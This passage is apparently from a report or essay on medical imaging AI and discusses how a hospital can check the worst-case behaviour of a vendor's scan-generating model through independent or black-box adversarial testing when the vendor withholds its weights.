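A hospital cannot answer these questions from an average SSIM or a statement that the model "passed adversarial testing". A vendor may refuse to release the weights for commercial reasons but agree to let an independent laboratory run the search on its premises. It could also offer a test version that accepts a patient's scan and a latent change and returns only the image. This would allow random latent tests and a slow search without gradients. If the vendor provides neither access nor its own results, the hospital should treat the tool's worst-case behaviour as unknown and acquire the real scan whenever losing a small lesion would change a patient's treatment.
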